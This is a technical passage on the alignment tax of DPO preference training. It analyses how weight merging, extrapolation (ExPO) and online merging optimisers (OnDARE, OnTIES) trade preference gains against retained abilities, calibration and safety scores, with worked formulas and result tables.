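DPO-Positive distinguishes the two policies most sharply. SquaredPO and importance weighting do not distinguish them this far from the reference, and rely on the training updates fading out before a policy gets there. But every loss in the table depends only on the probabilities of the two responses, so a policy that matched A on this pair but could no longer translate French would have the same loss as A in every row.

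Experiments show the same limitation. Yuan's retention term did not prevent the collapse in routing accuracy. Jian and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on correct and incorrect answers to 11 × 12. The correct answers became more likely, as intended. However, the response that the model had originally been most likely to give also became more likely, although it was among neither the correct nor the incorrect training answers.

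The main tests of DPO-Shift, SquaredPO and importance-weighted DPO used win rates, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. These would reveal a lost ability only if a test question required it.

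## Merging weights after training

Merging changes the finished model's weights rather than the training loss. It needs no data from earlier training stages, and it weakens every change that DPO made, including changes to behaviour that nobody thought to test.

### The line between two models

Let $\theta_r$ be the SFT model's weights and $\theta_d$ the DPO model's. Linear interpolation combines them as

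$$\theta(c)=(1-c)\,\theta_r+c\,\theta_d=\theta_r+c\,\tau_d,\qquad \tau_d=\theta_d-\theta_r$$

where $c$ is the DPO model's share, from 0 (the SFT model) to 1 (the DPO model). If a weight is 0.500 after SFT and 0.510 after DPO, then $c=0.8$ gives $0.2\times0.500+0.8\times0.510=0.508$. Every other weight follows the same rule. Merging requires no training, so a developer can try many values of $c$, whereas each new value of β requires another training run.

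Averaging the weights of two networks can fail because they may compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, so the average blends unrelated units. Models with a common starting point usually avoid this problem. The loss often stays low along the whole straight line between them, a property called linear mode connectivity. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) cites earlier work showing that fine-tuned models stay connected in this way to the model they started from. *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that moving along the line through two instruction-tuned models built on different pre-trained models easily led to a collapsed model.

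If DPO's weight changes are small enough, each logit changes roughly in proportion to $c$. The merged model's next-token probabilities are then roughly proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1-c}\,\pi_d^{\,c}$, where $\pi_d$ is the DPO model. If DPO had reached the ideal policy, proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, this mixture would be proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{cr/\beta}$, which is the ideal policy for a coefficient of $\beta/c$. Merging at $c=0.5$ is therefore a bit like doubling $\beta$ after training. Unlike a larger $\beta$ in DPO, merging also shrinks changes to responses missing from the preference data. The approximation may be poor in practice because outputs are so sensitive to DPO's weight changes.

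### Task arithmetic, DARE and TIES

Interpolation is a special case of task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2023. It treats parameter differences as vectors that developers can scale and add to a shared starting model $\theta_0$:

$$\theta=\theta_0+s_1\tau_1+s_2\tau_2+\dots$$

Adding several differences can cause interference, when one model's change to a weight cancels another's. DARE and TIES try to reduce it.

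DARE, introduced in *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023), keeps each entry of a weight difference with probability $p$, called the reserve rate. It divides the kept entries by $p$ and sets the rest to zero. For example, if $p=0.5$ and the difference is (4, −1, 2, −3), in thousandths, keeping the first and third entries gives (8, 0, 4, 0). Each entry is doubled half the time and set to zero otherwise, so its average value does not change.

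A layer's output sums contributions from many weights, so much of the random error cancels. *Language Models are Super Mario* reports that the model's internal representations kept a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the originals even with 90% of the entries removed. Dropping entries without rescaling usually gave worse results, and the gap grew at higher drop rates. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) argues that dropping entries at random is sufficient but not necessary. To first order, a difference changes the loss by the sum of each entry times the loss gradient for that weight, and the paper argues that only the selection among those products has to be random.

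Applying DARE to the weight changes from a single DPO run approximates the same DPO model with sparser changes, so it should not reduce the alignment tax by itself. DARE is more useful for combining several models, because if two sets of weight changes each keep a random 10% of their entries, they overlap in only about 1% of positions.

TIES, from *TIES-Merging* (2023), handles cases where the models being merged changed the same weight in opposite directions. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) describes the steps. TIES first takes each model's difference from the starting model and keeps only the largest entries. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining entries and takes the sign of the total. Finally, it averages only the entries with that sign, scales the result and adds it to the starting model.

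Suppose a developer runs DPO twice from the same SFT model, once for helpfulness and once for safety. The table shows four weights, in thousandths, where trimming keeps the largest half.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness difference | 4 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| Safety difference | −2 | 1 | 5 | −1 |
| Helpfulness, trimmed | 4 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Safety, trimmed | −2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
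| Sign of the total | + | none | + | − |
| TIES result | 4 | 0 | 5 | −3 |
| Task arithmetic, both scaled by 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | −2 |

Task arithmetic nearly cancels the change to the first weight, while TIES keeps the helpfulness change in full and discards the safety change.

The sign step probably matters more than trimming. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) merged four specialised versions of an encoder, a model that classifies text rather than writing it. Choosing signs without trimming kept 59% of the specialists' gains, while trimming without choosing signs kept 31%. But keeping only 20% of the entries also makes the whole change smaller, and the best full TIES merge, which kept 76% of the gains, scaled its result up by a factor of 1.5. Size may therefore explain part of the gap between choosing signs and trimming.

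Neither step helps much for merges on the line from an SFT model to its DPO model. These involve only one difference, so there are no signs to reconcile, as *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) notes of its own merges. The SFT difference $\tau_r$ could be used as the second vector, but Shiromani measured it to be at least 150 times as long as the DPO difference, so it would determine the sign in nearly every conflict.

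### A comparison with other remedies

Lin and colleagues were the first to systematically test merging as a remedy for the alignment tax. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on conversations, then trained it on preferences for helpful and harmless answers. Their main method was rejection sampling, in which the model generates 32 responses to each prompt and then trains on the one that a reward model scores highest. As the reward rose, performance on translation and reading comprehension steadily declined. Common-sense question answering improved at first, then declined too.

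They compared interpolation with these alternatives:

- stopping training early
- penalising the distance between the new weights and the SFT weights
- training only LoRA adapters
- penalising differences between the model's output probabilities and the SFT model's
- keeping a moving average of the weights during training

Every method reduced both the tax and the reward. Lin and colleagues therefore varied each method's settings and compared the resulting trade-off curves. At a given reward, interpolation generally preserved more ability than almost all the other methods.

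Interpolation also compared well with two remedies that Ouyang and colleagues had tried for InstructGPT. With PPO, it gave a much better trade-off than raising the KL penalty. Replaying pre-training text preserved reading comprehension better than interpolation did, but preserved common sense and translation less well. The largest replay run used about 1.6 billion tokens of pre-training text, four times the amount of preference-training data. This was only 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion tokens in the pre-training data, so the replayed text may have covered some abilities poorly.

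The choice of $c$ is less clear. Lin and colleagues recommend 0.2 because they say it reduces the tax without hurting reward. By their formula, this value keeps only a fifth of the change from preference training, which would probably lower reward. They may have meant to give the SFT model a weight of 0.2. Testing several values is safer than relying on either reading.

### Different shares for different layers

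Lin and colleagues also divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time, leaving the other two as they were after preference training. Averaging the block nearest the input improved both the reward and the benchmark scores with rejection sampling, PPO and DPO.

Their explanation is that early layers compute basic features, such as word representations, that many tasks share. Two models may rely on different features for the same purpose, and an averaged model can draw on both sets, which are less likely to fail together. They prove a version of this for a simple classifier, showing that averaging helps more when the tasks are similar and the models use different features. The proof does not cover deep language models, but it fits the result for the early layers.

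Heterogeneous Model Averaging (HMA) gives each block its own share. It fixes the mean share, which sets the overall strength of the merge, and searches for the best way to divide it among the blocks. To avoid another round of reinforcement learning, it samples responses from the preference-trained model, keeps about 2,000 from those with the highest reward, and picks the shares that make those responses most likely. HMA improved on uniform averaging for all three training methods. Six or nine blocks worked slightly worse than three, probably because the search overfitted to reward, since reward rose while reading comprehension fell.

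The next table compares two public DPO models with their HMA merges.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Reading comprehension | Common sense | French–English translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| With HMA | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| With HMA | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

All eight scores improved, though mostly by small amounts. With 805 test prompts, a difference of about one point in win rate could easily be due to chance. A fairer conclusion is that merging recovered a little ability with no visible loss in preference.

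Searching for shares can reintroduce the weakness of the modified losses. When Lin and colleagues used AdaMerging to choose a separate share for each layer to maximise reading comprehension, the merged model did poorly on common sense.

### Recovering calibration

Hu and colleagues examined how interpolating weights affects the output distribution, especially confidence. They interpolated between the pre-trained and released instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. These versions are separated by all of post-training, so the results do not isolate the effect of DPO.

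They measured calibration with expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by the model's confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. A model that is always 90% confident and right 40% of the time has an ECE of 0.5. Post-training made calibration worse in all seven Gemma and Qwen models they tested on MMLU-Pro, the knowledge test, whether or not accuracy improved. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%, with no matching gain in accuracy.

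The table shows merges of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. MATH here means only the hardest problems in that benchmark.

| Share of instruction-tuned model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pre-trained) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| 0.3 | 44.1% | 0.17 | 35.5% | 32.4% |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.0% |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.35 | 55.5% | 48.5% |
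| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 55.1% |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 55.8% |

Every merge with a share from 0.1 to 0.7 beat both parents on MMLU-Pro, so the gain does not depend on one particular share. The merged 27-billion-parameter model peaked at 51.9%, compared with 49.4% and 47.8% for its parents. The smaller Gemma models gained less over their instruction-tuned parents.

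These merges used spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. Linear interpolation, the simplest method, gave almost the same results and was therefore good enough here. A combination of DARE and TIES also gave similar results.

Merging also improved diversity. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the spread of answers in a human population, the best merge scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the pre-trained model and 18.2 for the instruction-tuned one. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that rescales a model's confidence, would be a simpler fix for calibration alone, but it needs labelled examples for each task and cannot correct a wrong top answer.

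Hu and colleagues describe their best merges as more accurate and better calibrated than the instruction-tuned parent, which is true on MMLU-Pro. But an even mixture of the 12-billion-parameter models loses almost 30 points on IFEval and 13 on MATH, which few developers would accept in an assistant. Giving the instruction-tuned model a share of 0.9 is more practical. This merge gains 1.6 points on MMLU-Pro and lowers ECE by a fifth, while IFEval and MATH each fall by less than a point.

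Safety declined much faster. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic language where higher scores are safer, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 43.2 before instruction tuning and 86.4 after it. At a share of 0.9, which mixes in 10% of the pre-trained weights, it scored 58.2, losing about two-thirds of the safety gain. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost all of its gain with the same mixture.

Hu and colleagues argue that no merge is less safe than the pre-trained model, which is already public. Their results do not fully support this, since Qwen's merges scored up to 2.5 points lower on ToxiGen. For a developer who would otherwise release the instruction-tuned model, the relevant comparison is with that model.

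### When a merge beats both parents

A merged model can outscore both of the models it combines only if the score peaks somewhere between them. MMLU-Pro scores for the Gemma models do peak there, possibly because a little post-training helps a model use its knowledge, while more disturbs that knowledge. IFEval scores keep rising until the merge is almost identical to the instruction-tuned model, so merging can only lose some of that gain.

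Merging can still be a good trade without such a peak. Suppose the SFT model is close to its best at an old ability, so that damage grows with the square of $c$, while reward grows in proportion to $c$. The merge then has half of the reward gain and a quarter of the damage at $c=0.5$, and 80% of the gain and 64% of the damage at $c=0.8$. ToxiGen shows the opposite shape, with most of the benefit appearing only near $c=1$, so even a small reduction in $c$ loses much of it.

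Zheng and colleagues found that models interpolated between an SFT model and its DPO model generally had rewards between those of the two. An over-optimised DPO model is the likely exception, since moving its weights part of the way back towards the SFT model could increase its reward.

### Merges in released models

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a merge that repaired a loss in long-document performance. The open 3-billion-parameter model was preference-trained with Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), a variant of DPO. Its scores improved in mathematics, coding, chat and several other areas, but fell on RULER, a long-document test.

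The developers averaged the checkpoints from APO training. They then merged this average, with a weight of 0.9, with an earlier checkpoint that handled long documents well, with a weight of 0.1. The merged model matched the base model's RULER score at lengths up to 128,000 tokens and performed well on a wide range of other tasks.

Hugging Face traced the loss mainly to an earlier stage that taught the model to reason, though preference training also contributed, as the APO data contained nothing longer than 24,000 tokens. Merging with only the SFT model would probably have failed, because that model had already been through the reasoning stage and a merge can restore an ability only if one of the merged models still has it.

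Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues (2026), in *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models*, used merging to add a language without losing others. They trained Qwen3 models on 446,000 examples, mostly in Wolof, a language spoken mainly in Senegal. They then ran DPO on about 234,000 preference pairs, none of them in Wolof, because the purpose was to strengthen general assistant behaviour.

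After SFT alone, the best merge gave the original model a weight of 0.4 and the SFT model 0.6. After DPO, the best was an equal average of the original, SFT and DPO models. If $\theta_0$ is the original model and $\tau_s$ and $\tau_d$ are the changes from SFT and DPO, the equal average is

$$\tfrac13\big[\theta_0+(\theta_0+\tau_s)+(\theta_0+\tau_s+\tau_d)\big]=\theta_0+\tfrac23\tau_s+\tfrac13\tau_d$$

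Averaging the base, SFT and DPO models with equal weights keeps two-thirds of the SFT change but only one-third of the DPO change. DPO and merging helped the larger models more than the smaller ones.

### Averaging along the training path

Developers can also average weights from different points in a single training run, as Hugging Face did with its APO checkpoints. A common version is the exponential moving average, which keeps a second copy of the weights and mixes in a share $\rho$ of the current weights after each step, as Gorbatovski and colleagues do with their reference model. This smooths out noise from individual batches but does little to keep the model near its starting point. With $\rho=0.01$, the SFT model's share after 1,000 steps is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. An equal average of all checkpoints keeps much more of the early model, and would lie halfway between the starting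 and final weights if they moved steadily in a straight line. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, the moving average gave a worse trade-off than interpolating directly with the SFT model.

*TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) averages policies from successive rounds of iterative DPO. In iterative DPO, the policy from each round generates new responses for the next round and serves as its reference, so mistakes learned from wrong labels can build up. TPMM-DPO replaces the reference with a weighted average of the policies so far. It learns weights that make the merged model favour the chosen responses in the preference data, with a bonus for spreading weight over several policies. Without the bonus, nearly all the weight went to one policy.

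Fu and Xue trained Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds with 10% of the preference labels deliberately reversed. The table gives win rates against the SFT model.

| Reference for the next round | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, prompts from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous policy | 61.5% | 59.7% | 51.1% |
| Equal average of policies | 62.4% | 63.7% | 57.2% |
| Learned average (TPMM-DPO) | 62.9% | 68.4% | 58.7% |

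Averaging prevented the decline in round 3. TPMM-DPO also helped when all the labels were correct, with a third-round win rate of 70.8% against 63.9%, so label noise does not fully explain the benefit. rDPO, a loss designed for noisy labels, reached 65.9% without merging, which was higher than the equal average.

The final model in TPMM-DPO is the last policy, not a merge, so the earlier models influence it only through the reference. The method may preserve earlier abilities, but Fu and Xue tested only preference. A similar idea had already worked in RLHF. In *Model Soup for Better RLHF*, Chegini et al. (2024) used an averaged model as the reference and reported that the policy could move further from it and reach higher rewards than with ordinary PPO.

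### Going past the DPO model

Zheng and colleagues use the line between the SFT and DPO models in the opposite direction. Their method, ExPO, continues beyond the DPO model:

$$\theta=\theta_d+a\,(\theta_d-\theta_r)$$

This is interpolation with $c=1+a$. The weight that moved from 0.500 to 0.510 becomes 0.513 when $a=0.3$. If reward is still rising when DPO stops, moving further in the same direction should raise it more.

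ExPO was tested on twelve public models trained with DPO or RLHF, using a reward model to choose $a$ between 0.1 and 0.5. All twelve improved on both AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. The largest gain in length-controlled win rate was 4.5 points, for the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model. Average scores on six general benchmarks also rose slightly overall, so the extra step caused little visible loss of general ability.

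ExPO helped most when DPO had used only part of the data. The table shows length-controlled win rates for versions of Zephyr-7B, whose SFT model scored 8.7%.

| Preference data used | DPO | DPO with ExPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% |

DPO on 20% of the data, followed by ExPO, beat ordinary DPO on the full dataset. The model trained on 40% of the data gained much less from ExPO, and even a small $a$ made its answers much longer. Zheng and colleagues suspect it had learned to favour length, since the preferred responses in the data were longer on average (319 tokens against 277). ExPO amplifies the changes made by DPO, including unwanted ones. The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model, for example, gained 10.1 points in uncorrected win rate but only 2.4 after correction for length.

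Extrapolation does not work for every pair of checkpoints. Zheng and colleagues found that extrapolating from a pre-trained model past its instruction-tuned version reduced reward. Hu and colleagues saw a much larger drop in performance when they did this with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. IFEval accuracy fell from 77.1% to 64.5% at $c=1.4$ and to 10.3% at $c=2$, where almost no MATH answers were correct. One reason may be that extending all of post-training by 40% moves the weights much further than extending DPO alone by the same proportion.

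## Merging parameter differences into each update

Offline merging blends models that have finished training, so it usually recovers lost abilities by giving up part of what the model learned from DPO. Lu and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, instead merge at every training step, so each merge changes the model used to compute the next gradient. They hoped training could then reach weights that both earn high reward and retain earlier abilities, which a single merge at the end rarely produces.

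The Qwen team has used the method in its own releases. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes using it to counter the alignment tax. For Qwen2, the team ran DPO first on existing preference pairs, then on new pairs that a reward model picked from the policy's own responses. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes one epoch of DPO with this optimiser on about 150,000 pairs.

### One training step

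An optimiser turns the gradient of the loss into a change in the weights. Online merging modifies only this step and not the DPO loss, so it also works with IPO, PPO and other preference methods. It computes the SFT difference $\tau_r=\theta_r-\theta_b$ once, before training, from the SFT weights $\theta_r$ and the pre-trained weights $\theta_b$.

Each step begins with Adam, the standard optimiser for language models. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients ($m$) and one of their squares ($v$):

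$$m\leftarrow b_1m+(1-b_1)g,\qquad v\leftarrow b_2v+(1-b_2)g^2,\qquad \Delta\theta=-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v+\epsilon}}$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $b_1$ and $b_2$ set how slowly the averages change, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Dividing by the square root of $v$ makes each weight move by roughly $\eta$ per step, however large or small its gradient.

The optimiser then keeps a fraction $p$ of the entries in each of $\Delta\theta$ and $\tau_r$ and sets the rest to zero. It weights the Adam step by $1-\alpha$ and the SFT difference by $\alpha$, combines them, and adds the result to the policy. The OnDARE version keeps entries at random, as DARE does, and adds the two parts together. The OnTIES version keeps the largest entries, as TIES does, and has a rule for entries with opposite signs.

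```
τ_r = θ_r − θ_b                      # once, before training
θ = θ_r;  m = 0;  v = 0
for each batch:
    g  = gradient of the DPO loss at θ
    m  = b1·m + (1 − b1)·g
    v  = b2·v + (1 − b2)·g²
    Δθ = −η·m / sqrt(v + ε)

    OnDARE:
        θ = θ + (1 − α)·keep_random(Δθ, p) + α·keep_random(τ_r, p)

    OnTIES:
        u = (1 − α)·keep_largest(Δθ, p)
        s = α·keep_largest(τ_r, p)
        θ = θ + (u + s where their signs agree,
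                 otherwise whichever is larger in size)
```

The learning rate $\eta$ scales the Adam step but not the SFT term, so if a schedule lowers $\eta$ towards zero late in training, the Adam steps shrink while the SFT term stays the same size.

### The first formula: a pull towards the SFT model

Lu and colleagues began with a more literal version of merging. At step $t$, the policy differs from the pre-trained model by $\tau^{(t)}=\theta^{(t)}-\theta_b$. Their first formula adds the new Adam step to this difference and merges the result with the SFT difference:

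$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta_b+\mathcal{F}\big(\tau^{(t)}+\Delta\theta^{(t)}\big)\oplus\mathcal{F}(\tau_r)$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ makes a difference sparse and $\oplus$ is the rule for combining two of them. To see what this does, keep every entry and use OnDARE's weighted sum for $\oplus$. The pre-trained weights then cancel:

$$\begin{aligned}\theta^{(t+1)}&=\theta_b+(1-\alpha)\big(\theta^{(t)}+\Delta\theta^{(t)}-\theta_b\big)+\alpha(\theta_r-\theta_b)\\&=(1-\alpha)\big(\theta^{(t)}+\Delta\theta^{(t)}\big)+\alpha\,\theta_r\end{aligned}$$

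This is linear interpolation with the SFT model, repeated after every step. Subtracting $\theta_r$ from both sides gives

$$\theta^{(t+1)}-\theta_r=(1-\alpha)\big(\theta^{(t)}-\theta_r+\Delta\theta^{(t)}\big)$$

Each step adds the new update to the difference between the policy's parameters and the SFT model's, then multiplies the total by $1-\alpha$. If the updates became zero, the policy would gradually return to the SFT model. If Adam kept producing the same update $\Delta\theta$, the difference would level off at $(1-\alpha)\Delta\theta/\alpha$, where the shrinkage at each step cancels the update.

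Lu and colleagues found this version unstable and hard to train to convergence. They don't explain why, but sparsification is a likely cause, because here it applies to everything the policy has learned since pre-training. If $p=0.5$ and there is no rescaling, half of the weights return to roughly their pre-trained values at every step. DARE's rescaling doubles the differences that remain, so a weight that keeps its difference for ten steps in a row ends up with a difference about 1,000 times too large.

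### The relaxed formula: a constant push

Their solution was to merge only the new update and leave the policy's existing difference alone:

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta_b+\tau^{(t)}+\mathcal{F}\big(\Delta\theta^{(t)}\big)\oplus\mathcal{F}(\tau_r)=\theta^{(t)}+\mathcal{F}\big(\Delta\theta^{(t)}\big)\oplus\mathcal{F}(\tau_r)$$

Lu and colleagues call this a relaxation, and argue that it keeps to the original idea because earlier steps have already merged $\tau^{(t)}$ with the SFT difference. But it changes what the method does. With every entry kept, the two formulas are

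$$\begin{aligned}\text{first:}\quad&\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}+(1-\alpha)\Delta\theta^{(t)}+\alpha\big(\theta_r-\theta^{(t)}\big)\\ \text{relaxed:}\quad&\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}+(1-\alpha)\Delta\theta^{(t)}+\alpha\big(\theta_r-\theta_b\big)\end{aligned}$$

The relaxed formula differs only in its last term, where $\theta_b$ replaces $\theta^{(t)}$. In the first formula, this term points from the policy back to the SFT model. It is zero when the two coincide and grows as they move apart. In the relaxed formula, it points from the pre-trained model to the SFT model and is the same at every step.

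DPO starts at the SFT model, so a push in that direction immediately carries the policy past it. If Adam proposed no changes at all, the policy after $T$ steps would be

$$\theta_r+T\alpha\,\tau_r=\theta_b+(1+T\alpha)\,\tau_r$$

This is extrapolation, as in ExPO, but along the line from the pre-trained model to the SFT model. The first formula acts like a penalty on squared distance from the SFT model, which is smallest at that model, while the relaxed formula acts like an unlimited bonus for moving along $\tau_r$.

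Following a single weight shows how much the formulas' results can differ. Suppose the weight is 0.0200 in the pre-trained model and 0.0210 after SFT, so its entry in $\tau_r$ is 0.0010. Adam computes a change of −0.000001 at every step, and $\alpha$ is 0.1, which is far too large for real training but makes the effect visible. The table assumes that sparsification keeps every entry.

| Steps | Adam alone | First formula | Relaxed formula |
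|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0210000 | 0.0210000 | 0.0210000 |
| 1 | 0.0209990 | 0.0209991 | 0.0210991 |
| 100 | 0.0209000 | 0.0209910 | 0.0309100 |

The first formula keeps the weight within 0.000009 of its SFT value. The relaxed formula moves it almost 0.01 in the opposite direction from Adam's proposed update, about ten times as far as SFT moved it.

### The same weight under OnDARE and OnTIES

OnDARE always adds the two parts if it has kept both. OnTIES adds them only if they have the same sign. For two entries $a$ and $b$ with opposite signs, it keeps the one with the larger absolute value and discards the other:

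$$a\oplus b=\begin{cases}a+b&\text{if } a \text{ and } b \text{ have the same sign}\\ a&\text{if the signs differ and } |a|>|b|\\ b&\text{if the signs differ and } |b|>|a|\end{cases}$$

The method compares the parts after weighting them by $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, so the merging weight helps determine which part is selected. For the weight above, the first step gives these results if sparsification keeps both entries.

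| $\alpha$ | Weighted Adam step | Weighted SFT difference | New weight, OnDARE | New weight, OnTIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.0000009 | +0.0001 | 0.0210991 | 0.0211000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | −0.0000009999999 | +0.0000000001 | 0.0209990001001 | 0.0209990000001 |

At $\alpha=0.1$, OnTIES discards the Adam step. At $\alpha=10^{-7}$, near where Lu and colleagues suggest starting the search, it discards the SFT difference. The two parts are equal in size when $\alpha$ is about 0.001. Above that value, the SFT part changes this weight by more than a normal Adam step would, so training cannot counteract it even if the DPO loss gets worse.

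At $\alpha=10^{-7}$, an SFT difference would have to be about 10 to outweigh an Adam step of 0.000001. No weight changes that much, so OnTIES almost always keeps the Adam step when the two conflict. It adds the SFT term only where Adam is moving the weight in the same direction, or where Adam's step is missing or close to zero, so it rarely stops DPO from undoing a change that SFT made.

The two versions also choose different weights to push. Because $\tau_r$ never changes, OnTIES keeps the same entries at every step, the ones that SFT changed most. OnDARE selects entries at random each time, so it eventually pushes every weight.

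But OnDARE seldom merges two values at the same weight. The code that Lu, Yu and colleagues released as *Online Merging Optimizers* includes an example script with a reserve rate of 1%. At that rate, if the two random selections are independent, a given weight receives both parts in one step out of 10,000 and doesn't change in 98% of steps.

### How strong the push is

The same script sets $\alpha$ to 10⁻⁷ and the learning rate to 10⁻⁶, and trains for two epochs. UltraFeedback contains about 61,000 pairs, so two epochs take about 950 steps at the batch size of 128 that Lu and colleagues used. If every entry were kept, these steps would add a total of $950\times10^{-7}$, or about 0.01%, of the SFT difference.

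For SFT differences of the size that Shiromani measured, this would move the weights by about 0.0014% of their norm, roughly a seventh of the smallest DPO change in the same models. The effect on the model's outputs is probably even smaller relative to DPO's, because the outputs are less sensitive to changes in SFT's direction than in DPO's. With OnDARE, a reserve rate of 1% cuts the average change by another factor of 100.

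Overshooting is less of a worry because the push is small. Zheng and colleagues saw reward fall when they extrapolated past an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B model, but they went 10% to 50% further along the line from the pre-trained model. The push at $\alpha=10^{-7}$ covers about a thousandth of their shortest distance, though it would cover nearly all of it at $\alpha=10^{-4}$ with every entry kept.

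Such a small push might be lost to rounding. Near 0.021, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.0000000019 apart, while the push on the example weight is 0.0000000001, so adding the push on its own leaves the weight unchanged. At $\alpha=10^{-7}$, a push on its own changes the stored weight only if SFT changed that weight by more than roughly 30% to 60% of its current value. If the code adds the push to an Adam step before updating the weight, some of the push can be preserved on average, because it occasionally changes which way the result rounds. But with a reserve rate of 1%, OnDARE rarely has both a push and an Adam step to add.

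Storing the weights only as 16-bit numbers would be worse, since even normal Adam steps can then be lost to rounding. Shiromani trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in bf16, a common 16-bit format, without keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights. At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, 99% of the weights never changed. How much rounding affects online merging depends on how the software stores the weights and in what order it adds the terms. Both are worth checking, because if the push rounds to zero, OnDARE becomes Adam with randomly omitted updates.

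### What the method can preserve

The relaxed formula favours the direction of the change that SFT made. Lu and colleagues similarly describe the aim as raising reward in the direction of SFT. The formula cannot keep the policy near the SFT model, because it does not depend on how far the policy has moved from that model.

The policy's movement away from the SFT model has a part along $\tau_r$ and a part at right angles to it. If DPO moves the policy back towards the pre-trained model, undoing some of SFT, OnDARE's push opposes that movement. But the push has no effect on movement at right angles to $\tau_r$, which includes almost every direction in which a model with billions of weights could drift.

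Habits that came from SFT, such as following a required format, therefore seem most likely to benefit. The method protects abilities from pre-training less directly. SFT may already have weakened some of these, and pushing further in the same direction could weaken them more. The DPO loss will counteract the push only where the push reduces the margins on the training pairs.

Lu and colleagues describe a larger $\alpha$ as stronger regularisation. That fits the first formula, in which a larger $\alpha$ keeps the policy closer to the SFT model. In the relaxed formula, a larger $\alpha$ slightly shrinks the Adam step but also adds movement away from the SFT model.

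The sparse Adam step could preserve more than the push does. If OnDARE keeps 1% of the entries and does not rescale them, each update moves a weight, on average, 1% as far as the full Adam step would. The policy then stays closer to the SFT model because it moves less, as it would with a lower learning rate. The reduction is less than a hundredfold in practice, because slower progress keeps the margins small and the gradients large for longer. Unlike the push, this reduction applies in every direction, so it could also protect pre-trained abilities.

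Setting $\alpha$ to zero leaves only the restraint. Lu and colleagues point out that OnDARE then becomes a form of gradient dropout, like the earlier method ChildTuning. Showing that the SFT difference itself helps therefore requires a comparison with $\alpha=0$ at the same reserve rate.

### Why the kept entries are not rescaled

OnDARE and OnTIES skip DARE's last step, which divides the kept entries by $p$. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this rescaling is essential in offline merging, but found that it harmed numerical stability over many optimisation steps.

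For a single merge, the random error from dropping and rescaling can be small. Shiromani derives a formula for it, as a share of the effect that the full difference has on the model's outputs:

$$\text{relative error}\approx\frac{1-p}{p\,\rho_{\text{sign}}}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{sign}}$ is the ratio of the output change the difference causes to the change it would cause if its entries kept their sizes but had random signs. For differences from released DPO models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, $\rho_{\text{sign}}$ ranged from 489 to 9,844. Keeping 1% of the entries should therefore add an error of only about 1% to 20%. The formula was accurate to within about a factor of two wherever DARE worked.

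Rescaling during training is riskier because training applies every enlarged step to the model. At $p=0.01$, an Adam step of 0.000001 becomes 0.0001, as if the learning rate for that weight were 100 times higher. The average over many steps would be right, but the next gradient is computed from the model after the enlarged step, and Adam's running averages carry the disturbance into later steps. This probably explains the instability, though Lu and colleagues report only that it occurred.

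Without rescaling, no weight moves further in a step than Adam and the small SFT term would take it. But the average update then depends on the reserve rate $p$. Lowering $p$ makes the updates sparser and also slows training, so comparing reserve rates fairly requires tuning the learning rate for each one. Lu and colleagues searched over four learning rates when they tested the optimiser's settings.

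### Merging every K steps

Lu and colleagues also describe step-K merging, which merges less often. The optimiser takes ordinary Adam steps and keeps a running total of their changes. Every K steps, it returns the weights to their values after the last merge, merges the accumulated change with $\tau_r$, and continues from the result.

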